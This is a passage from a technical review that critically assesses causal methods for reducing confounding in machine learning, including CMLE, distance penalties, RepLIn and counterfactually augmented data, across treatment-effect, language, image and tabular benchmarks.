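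The fixed rule is also a problem for Explicit CMLE, because a classifier that learned it perfectly would ignore the outcome. The version without the ideal classifier can therefore work only to the extent that its classifier has not learned the rule.

The term e^(t + x₇) dominates the first output. Under condition 3 its standard deviation is about 43, compared with about 3 for the confounders' terms. If a network is off by 10% on one case with x₇ = 3 and condition 3, where the term is about 403, the squared error is about 1,600. In a test set of 5,000, this single case adds 0.16 to the mean squared error if errors are averaged over the two outputs, or 0.33 if they are summed. Either amount is comparable to the gains in the table. Yet x₇ is not a confounder in the training data, so some of the differences between methods may reflect how well each network fitted a steep curve. The same term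 probably explains the high errors on the second shifted set, where large values of x₇ usually lead to condition 3.

A more informative simulation would choose the condition at random, with probabilities that depend on the score, and vary how strongly they depend on it. When they don't depend on it at all, there is no confounding to remove, so any advantage over MLE would have to come from something else.

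### IHDP, Jobs and Twins

The distance penalty had already been tested this way in medicine and economics. Shalit and colleagues compared TARNet, their two-headed network trained without the penalty, with CFR, the same network trained with it.

The main benchmark, IHDP, combines data on real children with simulated outcomes. Jennifer Hill built it in 2011 from a randomised trial of specialist home visits for premature infants with low birth weight. She kept 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers. She then removed the treated children with nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children who differed systematically. This breaks overlap, because the remaining children of nonwhite mothers are all untreated. A formula generates each child's test score with and without the visits.

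The Jobs dataset has real outcomes. It adds 2,490 untrained people from a national survey to a randomised trial of job training with 297 trainees and 425 controls. Nobody knows the effect of training on any individual, but the trial gives the average effect on the trainees. Researchers can also use the trial to estimate the policy risk, which is roughly what the unemployment rate would be if people received training exactly when the model predicted a benefit.

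For people outside the training data, the results were:

| Measure (lower is better) | No penalty | MMD penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, error in individual effects | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| IHDP, error in the average effect | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Jobs, policy risk | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jobs, error in the average effect on trainees | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.03 |

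Averaged over 1,000 simulated versions of the IHDP outcomes, the penalty clearly improved estimates of individual effects but made little difference to estimates of the average effect. It made no difference to the policy risk on Jobs. Shalit and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Jobs to the scoring, which can use only the randomised participants. Trainees and controls in that group are alike, so the penalty has no imbalance to correct.

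The design of the network mattered more than the penalty. An earlier balancing network, which received the treatment as one more input, had an error of 2.1 on IHDP, and TARNet accounted for most of the improvement from there to 0.76. The two networks also differ in other ways, but the comparison is relevant to CMLE, which uses the penalty without separate output heads.

Shalit and colleagues also varied the imbalance, unlike the CMLE simulation. They removed 347 of the 747 children from IHDP, choosing either random untreated children or the untreated children who most resembled the treated ones. The penalty's relative advantage persisted as the imbalance grew, which is good evidence that the penalty can help under strong confounding. Even the mildest setting kept the imbalance that Hill had introduced, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage disappears without confounding.

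Researchers later added Twins, which uses records of twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991 who weighed less than 2 kg. The heavier twin counts as treated and the lighter as untreated, and the outcome is death within a year. Both outcomes are real, and the experimenter hides one during training. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, call Twins "an interesting exception" among benchmarks. But twins can differ in more than weight, so one is only an approximate counterfactual for the other. The selection also varies between papers. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) uses 5,271 samples, and Panagopoulos uses 11,400.

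### Criticism of the benchmarks

All three datasets remain in use, for example in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), despite published criticism of IHDP in particular. Curth and van der Schaar examined the formula behind its outcomes. For a child with characteristics x, the expected scores are

untreated: exp((x + A)β)

treated: xβ − ω

Here A is a fixed offset, each simulated version draws new coefficients β, and ω sets the average effect on treated children to 4. Because of the exponential, the standard deviation of the effect between children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 over 100 versions, so a few extreme versions largely determine the average error.

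This could affect the comparison with and without the penalty. If the penalty raised the error by 0.1 in 90% of the versions and lowered it by 2.8 in the rest, the average would fall by 0.19, exactly the reported improvement from 0.95 to 0.76. There is no evidence that this happened, but the averages cannot rule it out. Reporting how often the penalty lowered the error would show whether it did.

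The formula also favours some methods over others. Both scores depend on the same combination xβ, which TARNet's shared layers can learn once and use for both treatments. The difference between the scores is harder to learn, so methods that estimate the effect directly are at a disadvantage. One such method, the causal forest, does far worse than TARNet on the original benchmark. When Curth and van der Schaar added the untreated score to the treated one, so that the effect became a simple linear function, the causal forest performed best throughout.

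They found the opposite bias in ACIC2016, a set of simulations from a competition. Its program converts counts into binary variables before computing the outcomes, which suits methods based on decision trees. Neural networks improved substantially when given the converted variables.

Curth and van der Schaar left the distance penalty out of their experiments to isolate other differences between methods. TARNet and CFR both have shared layers, so the advantage of those layers should largely cancel when the two are compared. The advantage remains in comparisons with other kinds of method, so a claim there to be the state of the art may partly reflect the choice of formula. In a follow-up, *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth, Svensson and colleagues add that partly simulated benchmarks need not share the properties of real data.

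### A re-evaluation in 2026

Panagopoulos compared treatment-effect methods on 112 partly simulated datasets and five real ones. The errors in individual effects include a direct comparison with and without the penalty:

| Benchmark | TARNet (no penalty) | CFR (penalty) | Separate boosted trees for each treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 3.10 | 2.84 | 1.74 |
| ACIC2016 | 4.08 | 4.42 | 1.29 |
| Twins | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

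The penalty again reduces the error on IHDP, by 8% instead of the original 20%, but increases it on ACIC2016. On Twins, all 19 methods score 0.32 or 0.33, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes between them. Deaths are rare and hard to predict for an individual child, so even a better method may not score much better.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and the comparison between the two networks and the boosted trees is unfair because Panagopoulos tuned the trees but ran TARNet and CFR with default settings. TARNet's error on IHDP is more than three times the 0.95 that Shalit and colleagues reported, so the implementation and settings evidently affect the error far more than CFR's penalty does. The default penalty strength may also be wrong for ACIC2016.

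One measure that can be computed on real data is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people among the 20% with the largest predicted benefit. With the penalty, this difference rose from 1.64 to 2.28 on a health survey but fell from −2.49 to −4.65 on a retail dataset. None of the three methods that did best against the simulated truth on the partly simulated benchmarks was among the best on real data.

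Panagopoulos also tested six methods on an advertising dataset of nearly 14 million records and on a copy with the same inputs and treatments but simulated outcomes. The best method differed between the two versions, although several did well on both. The measures of success also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulating the outcomes. Panagopoulos acknowledges that the real datasets cannot show which method estimates individual effects correctly.

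## Tests on language and images

Researchers can calculate the interventional risk in a simulation, but not for real sentences and photographs. For these, they test their models on data in which an unwanted association is weaker than in training, or ask people to judge the output. A better score could mean that a method removed confounding, but it could also come from extra training data, a penalty that reduces overfitting, or different training settings, so the choice of baseline matters.

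### Generated hypotheses for language inference

Wang and colleagues tested CMLE on natural language inference, with the premise as X, the hypothesis as Y and the label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) as T. They proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, on the SNLI and MNLI datasets, so that it writes a hypothesis for a given premise and label.
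2. Use BART to generate two more hypotheses for each of the roughly 943,000 training examples.
3. Discard every generated hypothesis that a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa does not assign to the intended label.
4. Fine-tune a new copy of RoBERTa on the original examples and the remaining generated ones.

The experiment used three versions of BART, trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, Implicit CMLE and Explicit CMLE. The maximum likelihood version controls for the effect of extra data. A fourth model, RoBERTa trained without generated data, also did the filtering.

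Besides the usual test data, they used ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples in three parts, A1 to A3. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 | All ANLI | SNLI | MNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, original data | 47.3 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 31.3 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| MLE, with generated data | 47.2 | 25.4 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Implicit CMLE | 47.0 | 27.1 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
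| Explicit CMLE | 47.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 32.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

Accuracy on the ordinary data hardly changed. Accuracy on ANLI rose from 31.3% to 32.2%, or about 27 more correct answers out of 3,200, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they report no significance test or spread between training runs. The comparison with the extra-data control gives slightly stronger evidence, with a gain of 1.4 points, or about 43 answers.

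All four models score below one third on ANLI overall, which is worse than always giving the same label would score on a balanced test set, though they beat chance on A1. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool trained models, and for A2 and A3 those models were versions of RoBERTa, which would explain why another RoBERTa scores so badly there. Much stronger language models have appeared since RoBERTa's release in 2019, so these scores are useful only for comparing training methods.

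The control also received less training data than the CMLE models. RoBERTa accepted about 66% of the hypotheses from the ordinary BART, but 95% of those from Explicit CMLE on SNLI and 86% on MNLI. If the filter kept training examples at the same rates, it left about 1.24 million generated examples for the control and 1.72 million for Explicit CMLE.

The generated hypotheses themselves improved much more than the final classifier. Wang and colleagues chose 200 premises and asked crowd workers to label the hypotheses that each version of BART had written for them. The workers' labels matched the intended ones at these rates:

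| BART trained by | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 46.8% | 48.3% |
| Implicit CMLE | 69.6% | 57.7% |
| Explicit CMLE | 70.8% | 62.4% |

The 24-point gain on SNLI is far too large to be sampling error in a study of this size. Since a random label would match a third of the time, the ordinary BART made little use of the label it received, and both CMLE versions used it much more.

Many of the labels in the added data were probably still wrong, since RoBERTa accepted many hypotheses whose labels crowd workers rejected. If the workers were right, at least a quarter of the accepted SNLI hypotheses from Explicit CMLE had the wrong label. This may be one reason better generation improved classification so little.

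### Did the premise affect the label?

CMLE removes the arrow from X to T, so it can reduce confounding here only if some premises were more likely than others to receive a particular label. By the usual account, crowd workers for SNLI and MNLI each saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label, which would give every premise the same mix of labels. Wang and colleagues mention only that workers wrote hypotheses for given labels and that the labels are "pretty balanced". Balance over the whole dataset would not show that the labels are balanced for each premise, but anyone with the data can check by counting them.

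If the usual account is right, every premise has p(t | x) = 1/3, the same probability the intervention would assign. The intervention then changes nothing, and ordinary maximum likelihood already minimises the interventional risk as far as the data and the model allow. If researchers later dropped some examples, p(t | x) could differ slightly from 1/3, but that would not explain a gain of 24 points.

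The intervention does not address the best-known shortcut in these datasets. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model given only the hypothesis predicted the label much better than a majority guess. Suppose workers often write a contradiction by adding the word "not". This habit is part of p(y | x, t), which the intervention does not change. A classifier trained on the interventional distribution would still learn that "not" suggests contradiction, and a generator trained on the same data would put more such sentences into the augmented set.

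The CMLE generators must then have followed their labels better for some reason other than the removal of confounding. Explicit CMLE probably did so because its loss directly penalises a hypothesis that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. Implicit CMLE is harder to explain. Its penalty measures the distance between premises with different labels, but each premise has one hypothesis per label, so the groups contain the same premises and the true distance is zero. Small batches bias the estimated distance upward, which may still draw all premises closer together and make BART more dependent on the label, but no experiment has tested this.

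A direct test would be to split each batch at random, ignoring the labels, and penalise the distance between the two groups. If the hypotheses improved just as much, the benefit would come from regularisation.

### Captions that mention absent objects

The second application was image captioning, where X is the image, Y is the caption and T records whether the caption mentions an object that isn't in the image. The standard MSCOCO dataset contains only human captions, which are mostly accurate, so Wang and colleagues had to create the false ones. They used BERT to replace single object words, which produced 648,550 false captions for 93,004 of the 113,287 training images. They then trained a captioning model on both human and false captions, with a token marking which kind each caption was.

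To identify false objects they used CHAIR, the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues developed for their study of imaginary objects. It extracts the object words from a caption and compares them with the objects that annotators recorded for the image. The results on 5,000 test images were:

| Method | Captions with a false object | False share of objects mentioned | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, human captions only | 7.3% | 5.3% | 106.7 |
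| MLE, with false captions | 8.0% | 5.8% | 102.1 |
| Implicit CMLE | 6.8% | 4.9% | 105.2 |
| Explicit CMLE | 7.0% | 5.0% | 105.5 |

CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, and higher is better. Compared with ordinary training on human captions, Implicit CMLE produced about 25 fewer captions with a false object, and Explicit CMLE about 15 fewer. With 5,000 images, a difference of 25 is about one standard error if we treat the two sets of captions as independent. Implicit CMLE produced 60 fewer such captions than ordinary training on the enlarged data, which is a clearer improvement, but that baseline had become worse than the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training failed to learn how the token relates to the caption and so confused the two kinds of caption.

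People saw a larger difference. Seven crowd workers judged the captions for each of 150 images, and a majority vote decided which caption was best:

| | MLE | MLE, with false captions | Implicit CMLE | Explicit CMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful to the image | 20.7% | 13.3% | 28.7% | 32.0% |
| Most informative | 21.4% | 14.7% | 27.2% | 32.7% |
| Best overall | 17.4% | 12.6% | 30.6% | 32.7% |
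| Judged accurate (separate question) | 60.2% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 69.1% |

Explicit CMLE won the overall vote for about 49 images and ordinary training for 26, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the study included only images for which all four methods produced different captions. If the methods often produced the same caption, the difference over the whole test set would be smaller.

The case for a causal explanation is weak here too. The researchers made the false captions from the true ones, so most training images have both kinds, and the image had limited influence on T. The roughly 20,000 images without any false captions are an exception, and they also violate overlap. The association between bathrooms and toilets exists within the human captions, where T is "true", so setting T from outside does not remove it.

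The model gained a large set of negative examples, each an accurate caption with one object replaced. Learning to tell these apart from true captions is a sensible way to reduce errors, regardless of the causal graph. A model trained to avoid the same false captions, but without any causal derivation, would have been a useful baseline. Neither MLE baseline is trained to avoid false captions, so the improvement over them doesn't show whether the derivation helped.

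### A confounder dictionary for a multimodal model

Four years later, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the same kind of error in LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. In *Causal-LLaVA*, they first examined the model's internal representations and found that its representation of "dining table" was close to those of the objects that most often appear with it in the training data. This clustering was weak in the image encoder's output but strong after the projector, which converts image features into input for the language model.

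Their remedy adds a confounder dictionary to the projector and to the last layer of the language model. Each entry is the average representation of one kind of object, and the system combines the entries using the averaged-logit approximation. The changes relative to the original models, in percentage points, were:

| Base model | Captions with a false object | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial |
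|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | −2.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | −2.1 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The absent objects are arbitrary in the random version, common in the popular version, and in the adversarial version ones that often occur with the objects in the picture. For all three models, scores improved least on the adversarial questions, where they should have improved most if the dictionary mainly removed the effect of co-occurrence.

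Hu and colleagues also depart from back-door adjustment by letting the weights on the entries depend on the current input, as Xu and colleagues do with their dictionary of speakers. This brings the calculation closer to the observational weighting that the method was meant to replace.

We can't separate the effect of the dictionary from that of a larger model, because no comparison gives the original LLaVA the same number of extra parameters. The researchers also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate when pretraining the first version of LLaVA. False objects became noticeably rarer in the two models of that version, whereas LLaVA-1.5, for which they report no change in these settings, improved by only 0.7 points from a baseline of 52.1%. Retraining the original LLaVA with the new settings would show how much of the gain comes from the settings.

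A model can lower its share of captions with a false object simply by mentioning fewer objects, as an ablation of the new module shows. Two variants reduced that share from 29.5% to about 17%, but they also mentioned only about 17% of the objects that were present, down from 50%, and nearly a quarter of the objects they did mention were false. Hu and colleagues' main results avoid this problem, since the share of present objects mentioned rose slightly for all three models. Wang and colleagues do not report that share for CMLE, although their crowd workers found its captions more informative.

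### Birds, backgrounds and chest X-rays

A test isolates confounding better when researchers control its strength. In *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar and colleagues did this by placing photographed gulls and warblers on water or land backgrounds. The background matched the bird 90% of the time in one training set and was independent of it in the other. They tested each model on sets with many degrees of association between bird and background, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

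When bird and background were independent in training, there was no confounding to remove, but models trained with the distance penalty still did better than ordinarily trained models, even on test data like their training data. The penalty was acting as a regulariser, as Makar and colleagues had predicted from their theory. If we know that the background is irrelevant, we can exclude models that use it, and we then need fewer examples to find a good model among the rest.

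The full method combined the penalty with weights that make bird and background independent. With the 90% association, it did best overall, and its advantage grew as the test data became less like the training data. In the ablations, most of this gain came from also using the weights inside the penalty. The same penalty without weights gave steady but poor predictions across the test sets, as expected, since it forces the model to discard information about the bird.

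They also tested models on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. They left out many healthy women, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. This made the patient's sex a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The table gives the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (the AUROC), averaged over five runs. Guessing gives 0.5.

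| Method | Sex and disease linked as in training | Sex and disease unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method did best on the shifted test set, where sex provides no information. All the methods used the same X-rays, so extra data cannot explain the difference.

However, the ordinary baseline is suspiciously weak. Of the training patients, 30% had pneumonia, which means that a quarter were women. Flagging every woman would catch 75% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flag 3.6% of the other patients, for an AUROC of 0.86. Ordinary training should have found at least this shortcut, but it reached only 0.71 on data like its training data, with a standard error of 0.06. Poor or unstable optimisation seems a more likely cause than confounding, so the gap between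 0.62 and 0.75 probably overstates the method's benefit.

Comparing the full method with weighting alone is safer, because both had about the same AUROC on data like the training set. Adding the penalty raised AUROC on the shifted set from 0.69 to 0.75, a gain of about three standard errors. The full method's AUROC was still 0.10 lower on the shifted set than on data like the training set. A model that ignored sex would score about the same on both, so the penalty did not remove the shortcut completely.

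### Faces and comments with an artificial link

The weights used by Makar and colleagues require a label for the unwanted variable, but no experiment. If some of the training data come from an intervention, we can also use the independence that the intervention creates. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* proposes a method, called RepLIn, for two variables A and B where A normally affects B. The network learns a separate representation for each. RepLIn adds two terms to the loss:

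1. On the interventional samples only, it penalises statistical dependence between the representation of A and that of B.
2. On all samples, it rewards dependence between each representation and its own label, so that the network cannot satisfy the first term by learning nothing useful.

The main baseline trains on the same samples as RepLIn and also puts the interventional samples in separate batches, so RepLIn's advantage comes from its added loss terms, not from extra data.

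One experiment used photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, with smiling as A and gender as B. Another used online comments, with a mention of women as A and toxicity as B. Both simulated interventions by selecting examples, without altering any face or comment. The researchers selected the "observational" examples so that A and B were associated, and the "interventional" examples so that the two were independent. This is a reasonable way to create a shift of known strength, but it provides no evidence about real interventions, which might also change other features of an image.

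RepLIn had a smaller relative drop in accuracy from observational to interventional data than the baseline on both faces and comments. On faces, the difference was 4 to 7 percentage points. However, a model can have a small drop because it does badly on both kinds of data. In a synthetic test with two binary variables, where half the data were interventional, GroupDRO, a method that focuses on the worst-performing group, had a drop of 2%. But its interventional accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for RepLIn.

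That synthetic test also measured how much interventional data the method needs. The figures are accuracy in predicting A on interventional data:

| Interventional share of training data | Baseline with separate batches | RepLIn with separate batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 87.9% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 78.4% |

A second synthetic test, with five variables, was less encouraging. When half the data was interventional, RepLIn raised accuracy on one of the tasks from 80% to 95%. When only a tenth was interventional, it scored 72%, compared with 74% for the baseline. More complicated graphs may therefore need more interventional data than most projects could collect.

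In the two-variable test, networks with a large drop in accuracy always had strongly dependent representations on interventional data, but some networks with strong dependence had little or no drop. Dependence may be necessary for this kind of failure, at least in that example, but it isn't sufficient. The face and comment experiments add both terms together, so we can't tell how much each term contributes.

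### Images from a steered generator

Most image collections have no labels for background or viewpoint, which rules out weighting and RepLIn. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, instead used BigGAN, an image generator that produces a picture of a requested category from random numbers. Earlier research had found directions in BigGAN's internal representation that change the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every category. Mao and colleagues moved a random distance along these directions to produce pictures whose viewpoint and background depended less on the category, and added them to the ImageNet training set.

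An ordinary sample from the generator would not serve this purpose, because the generator reproduces the associations in its own training data. If ladles usually appear with a hand in ImageNet, they will usually do so in the generated pictures. Unsteered samples are therefore a natural control for extra data. The table gives results for a small network, ResNet-18:

| Training images | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error (lower is better) |
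|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.5% | 68.8% | 87.2 |
| With unsteered samples | 20.6% | 69.2% | 86.5 |
| With steered samples | 22.1% | 70.4% | 74.7 |

ObjectNet is a set of photographs taken with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. The corruption error measures a model's error on images damaged in 15 ways, such as by noise or blur, and is scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100.

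Steering was clearly better than plain sampling on ObjectNet, with an advantage of 1.3 to 2.8 points across two network sizes and two sets of standard augmentations. The published comparison also includes a gain of over 9 points for the larger network, from 30.0% to 39.4%, but most of that came from rotating the images and changing their colours, which raised accuracy to 37.4% without any generated pictures. The larger networks with generated pictures also received 40 more epochs of training than the ImageNet-only network, so the longer training may explain some or all of the remaining 2 points.

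The gains do not fit a purely causal explanation. The small network improved by 1.6 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and by 1.3 or 1.6 points on ObjectNet, depending on the standard augmentations. A method that worked mainly by removing confounding should help much more on ObjectNet, because the usual backgrounds are informative in ImageNet but not in ObjectNet. The largest improvement was in resistance to corruption, including random noise, which is not a confounder in ImageNet. General regularisation would explain all three results, although a causal benefit may be part of the gain on ObjectNet.

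Mao and colleagues also trained networks on generated pictures alone and tested them on ImageNet, so mixing real and generated data could not have affected the results. With the same setting for how varied the generator's random numbers were, steering raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.1%. Networks trained on unsteered samples reached 42.7% at the best setting, so sampling more varied pictures could achieve part of the six-point gain without steering.

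One could separate the effect of variety from that of independence by moving the pictures just as far along the same directions, but in a way that depends on the category. The pictures would be equally varied, while background and category would remain associated. If accuracy on ObjectNet rose by the same amount, independence would not explain the gain.

The paper's theory doesn't settle this. It bounds P(y | do(x)) with the same kind of range as Manski and Nagin, using the image x in place of the treatment. The range has width 1 − P(x | z), where P(x | z) is the probability of the image under the chosen steering z. Mao and colleagues argue that a larger P(x | z) narrows the range and so gives a better classifier, and in their experiments accuracy did rise with their estimate of P(x | z). But any particular photograph has a probability very close to zero, so the range runs from almost 0 to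 almost 1 with or without steering. The estimate does measure how well the generated pictures cover real ones, and better coverage would improve a classifier whether or not it removed any confounding.

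## Comparisons with ordinary training

Most of the gains described so far were reported by the people who developed the method, who had more reason to tune it than to tune the baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) avoided this problem by testing nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the classifier has to work on a domain absent from training. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The theory behind CMLE provides no usable rule for choosing α, the strength of its penalties.

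### Causal features in tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, made a similar comparison for tables of personal data. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they sorted the features by their relation to the target:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
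- Arguably causal features include these and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the target.

In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking are causal, high blood pressure is anti-causal, and obesity and diet are only arguably causal because a diagnosis also changes people's habits. The causal sets are often very small, with 4 of 23 features in the income task and 5 of 7,491 in the hospital mortality task.

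Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, tuning every method the same way and selecting models by their accuracy on the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to error bars. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. They lost more only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal models' accuracy held steady because they predicted the majority label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had such features.

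Causal training methods did not help either. One of them, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), tries to learn a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, neither IRM nor four similar methods improved on ordinary models using the arguably causal features.

The researchers may have misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to check, including models on 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Models for this task were more accurate in the new domain without the feature for which skill the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects the answer, so this exception doesn't favour causal features.

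Choosing causal features differs from training on an interventional distribution because the model is still fitted to the observational distribution, only with fewer features. In the hospital example, age and treatment both cause recovery, so a causal selection would keep both and leave the doctors' habits in the data. When CMLE predicts the treatment instead, recovery is an effect of the target, so a causal selection would discard it, even though CMLE is designed to use it as evidence.

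The study therefore doesn't test CMLE or propensity weighting, but it challenges an assumption behind them, that non-causal associations often fail to hold in new data. In these 16 tasks, those associations evidently remained reliable enough to be useful.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one explanation, which is that the most accurate possible classifier is the same for every domain if each domain is a positive reweighting of every other. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label. But when CMLE predicts the treatment, the weights also depend on the label. In the earlier example, the reweighting changed the best guess for a recovered young patient from surgery to the drug.

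### Replies to the tabular study

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, provide more detail on how much each group of features contributes. Using Nastl and Hardt's classification, they report these out-of-domain accuracies in percent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
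| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For the first three methods, nearly all the improvement comes from adding plausible causes. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by less than two points for every method, and does not always improve it. This suggests that the causal models did badly mainly because their lists of causes were too short, and that the headline result is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it appears.

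Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden confounders. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can still reveal something about an unrecorded cause. The linear example from the minimax argument shows how. There V := H + ε and Y := V + H, where H is hidden. Now add a feature W := H + η, with η independent of the rest and of variance 1. W doesn't affect Y, but it is a noisy measurement of H. The mean squared errors are:

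| Predictor | Training distribution | After V is made independent of H |
|---|---|---|
| Causal slope, V only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least squares, V only | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Least squares, V and W | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The model with the non-causal feature predicts better than the causal model even after an intervention that removes the confounding. The intervention in the table keeps the variance of V at 2. If it also raised the variance above 4, the causal slope would predict better.

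Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, question whether the features were correctly classified as causal or non-causal. They re-examined three tasks where the causal models had done especially badly, and found that many of the "causal" features were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many of the non-causal features it hardly changed. Since a causal mechanism should stay the same, they conclude that the classification was wrong or that confounders were missing. A third possibility is that the other causes of the target were distributed differently in the new domain, which can change the relation between one cause and the target without changing the mechanism.

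In the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, the outcome is a stable part plus s times a second part, with noise of variance 1. In training, s = 1. If the second part has variance v and is independent of the first, a smaller model that ignores it has an error of 1 + s²v in the new domain, while a model that uses it has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²v. The smaller model therefore has the lower error only if s falls below one half. Machlanski and colleagues tested s = 1 and s = −1, which reverses the relation. They call the second part non-causal, but their equation computes the outcome from it, so the example is about stable and unstable features rather than causal and non-causal ones.

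The benchmarks may also contain few harmful shifts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that on many popular benchmarks the new data do not include changes that would make a spurious association misleading. Ordinary training then wins because the test lacks the problem that the other methods are meant to solve. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of widely used benchmarks found groups of test examples from the new data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do not do better. The examples in these groups have related content, which suggests that the search did not find only mislabelled examples.

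These objections explain why causal methods might fail on the existing tests, but they don't show that the methods succeed elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, but that its supporters have to provide real datasets on which causal methods perform better.

### Counterfactually edited text

Work on edited text is closer to interventional training because it changes the training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. If a worker leaves the film's genre alone, the genre appears once with each label, so it does not predict the label in the combined data, just as it would not if labels were assigned at random. The procedure resembles Explicit CMLE with people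 in place of the generator.

A small recurrent network, trained from scratch, had these accuracies:

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on both original and edited reviews clearly helps, but the edited test reviews came from the same editing project as the edited training reviews, so the network may partly have learned how crowd workers edit.

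In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman fine-tuned RoBERTa for natural language inference on three training sets: 8,300 original and edited examples from Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals that workers had edited. They then tested the models on MNLI, whose texts come from other sources. Training on the original and edited examples together gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples.

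Models trained with the edited data did worse on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the correct label unchanged but contains a negation, which models associate with contradiction. Their accuracy was lower than even that of models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

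Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirm that the edits strengthened this association, and offer a more general explanation for the disappointing results. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears with both labels, so a model can learn from this pair that only the verb matters. It may then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something". The edit removes the influence of irrelevant words, but also of relevant words the worker happened not to change.

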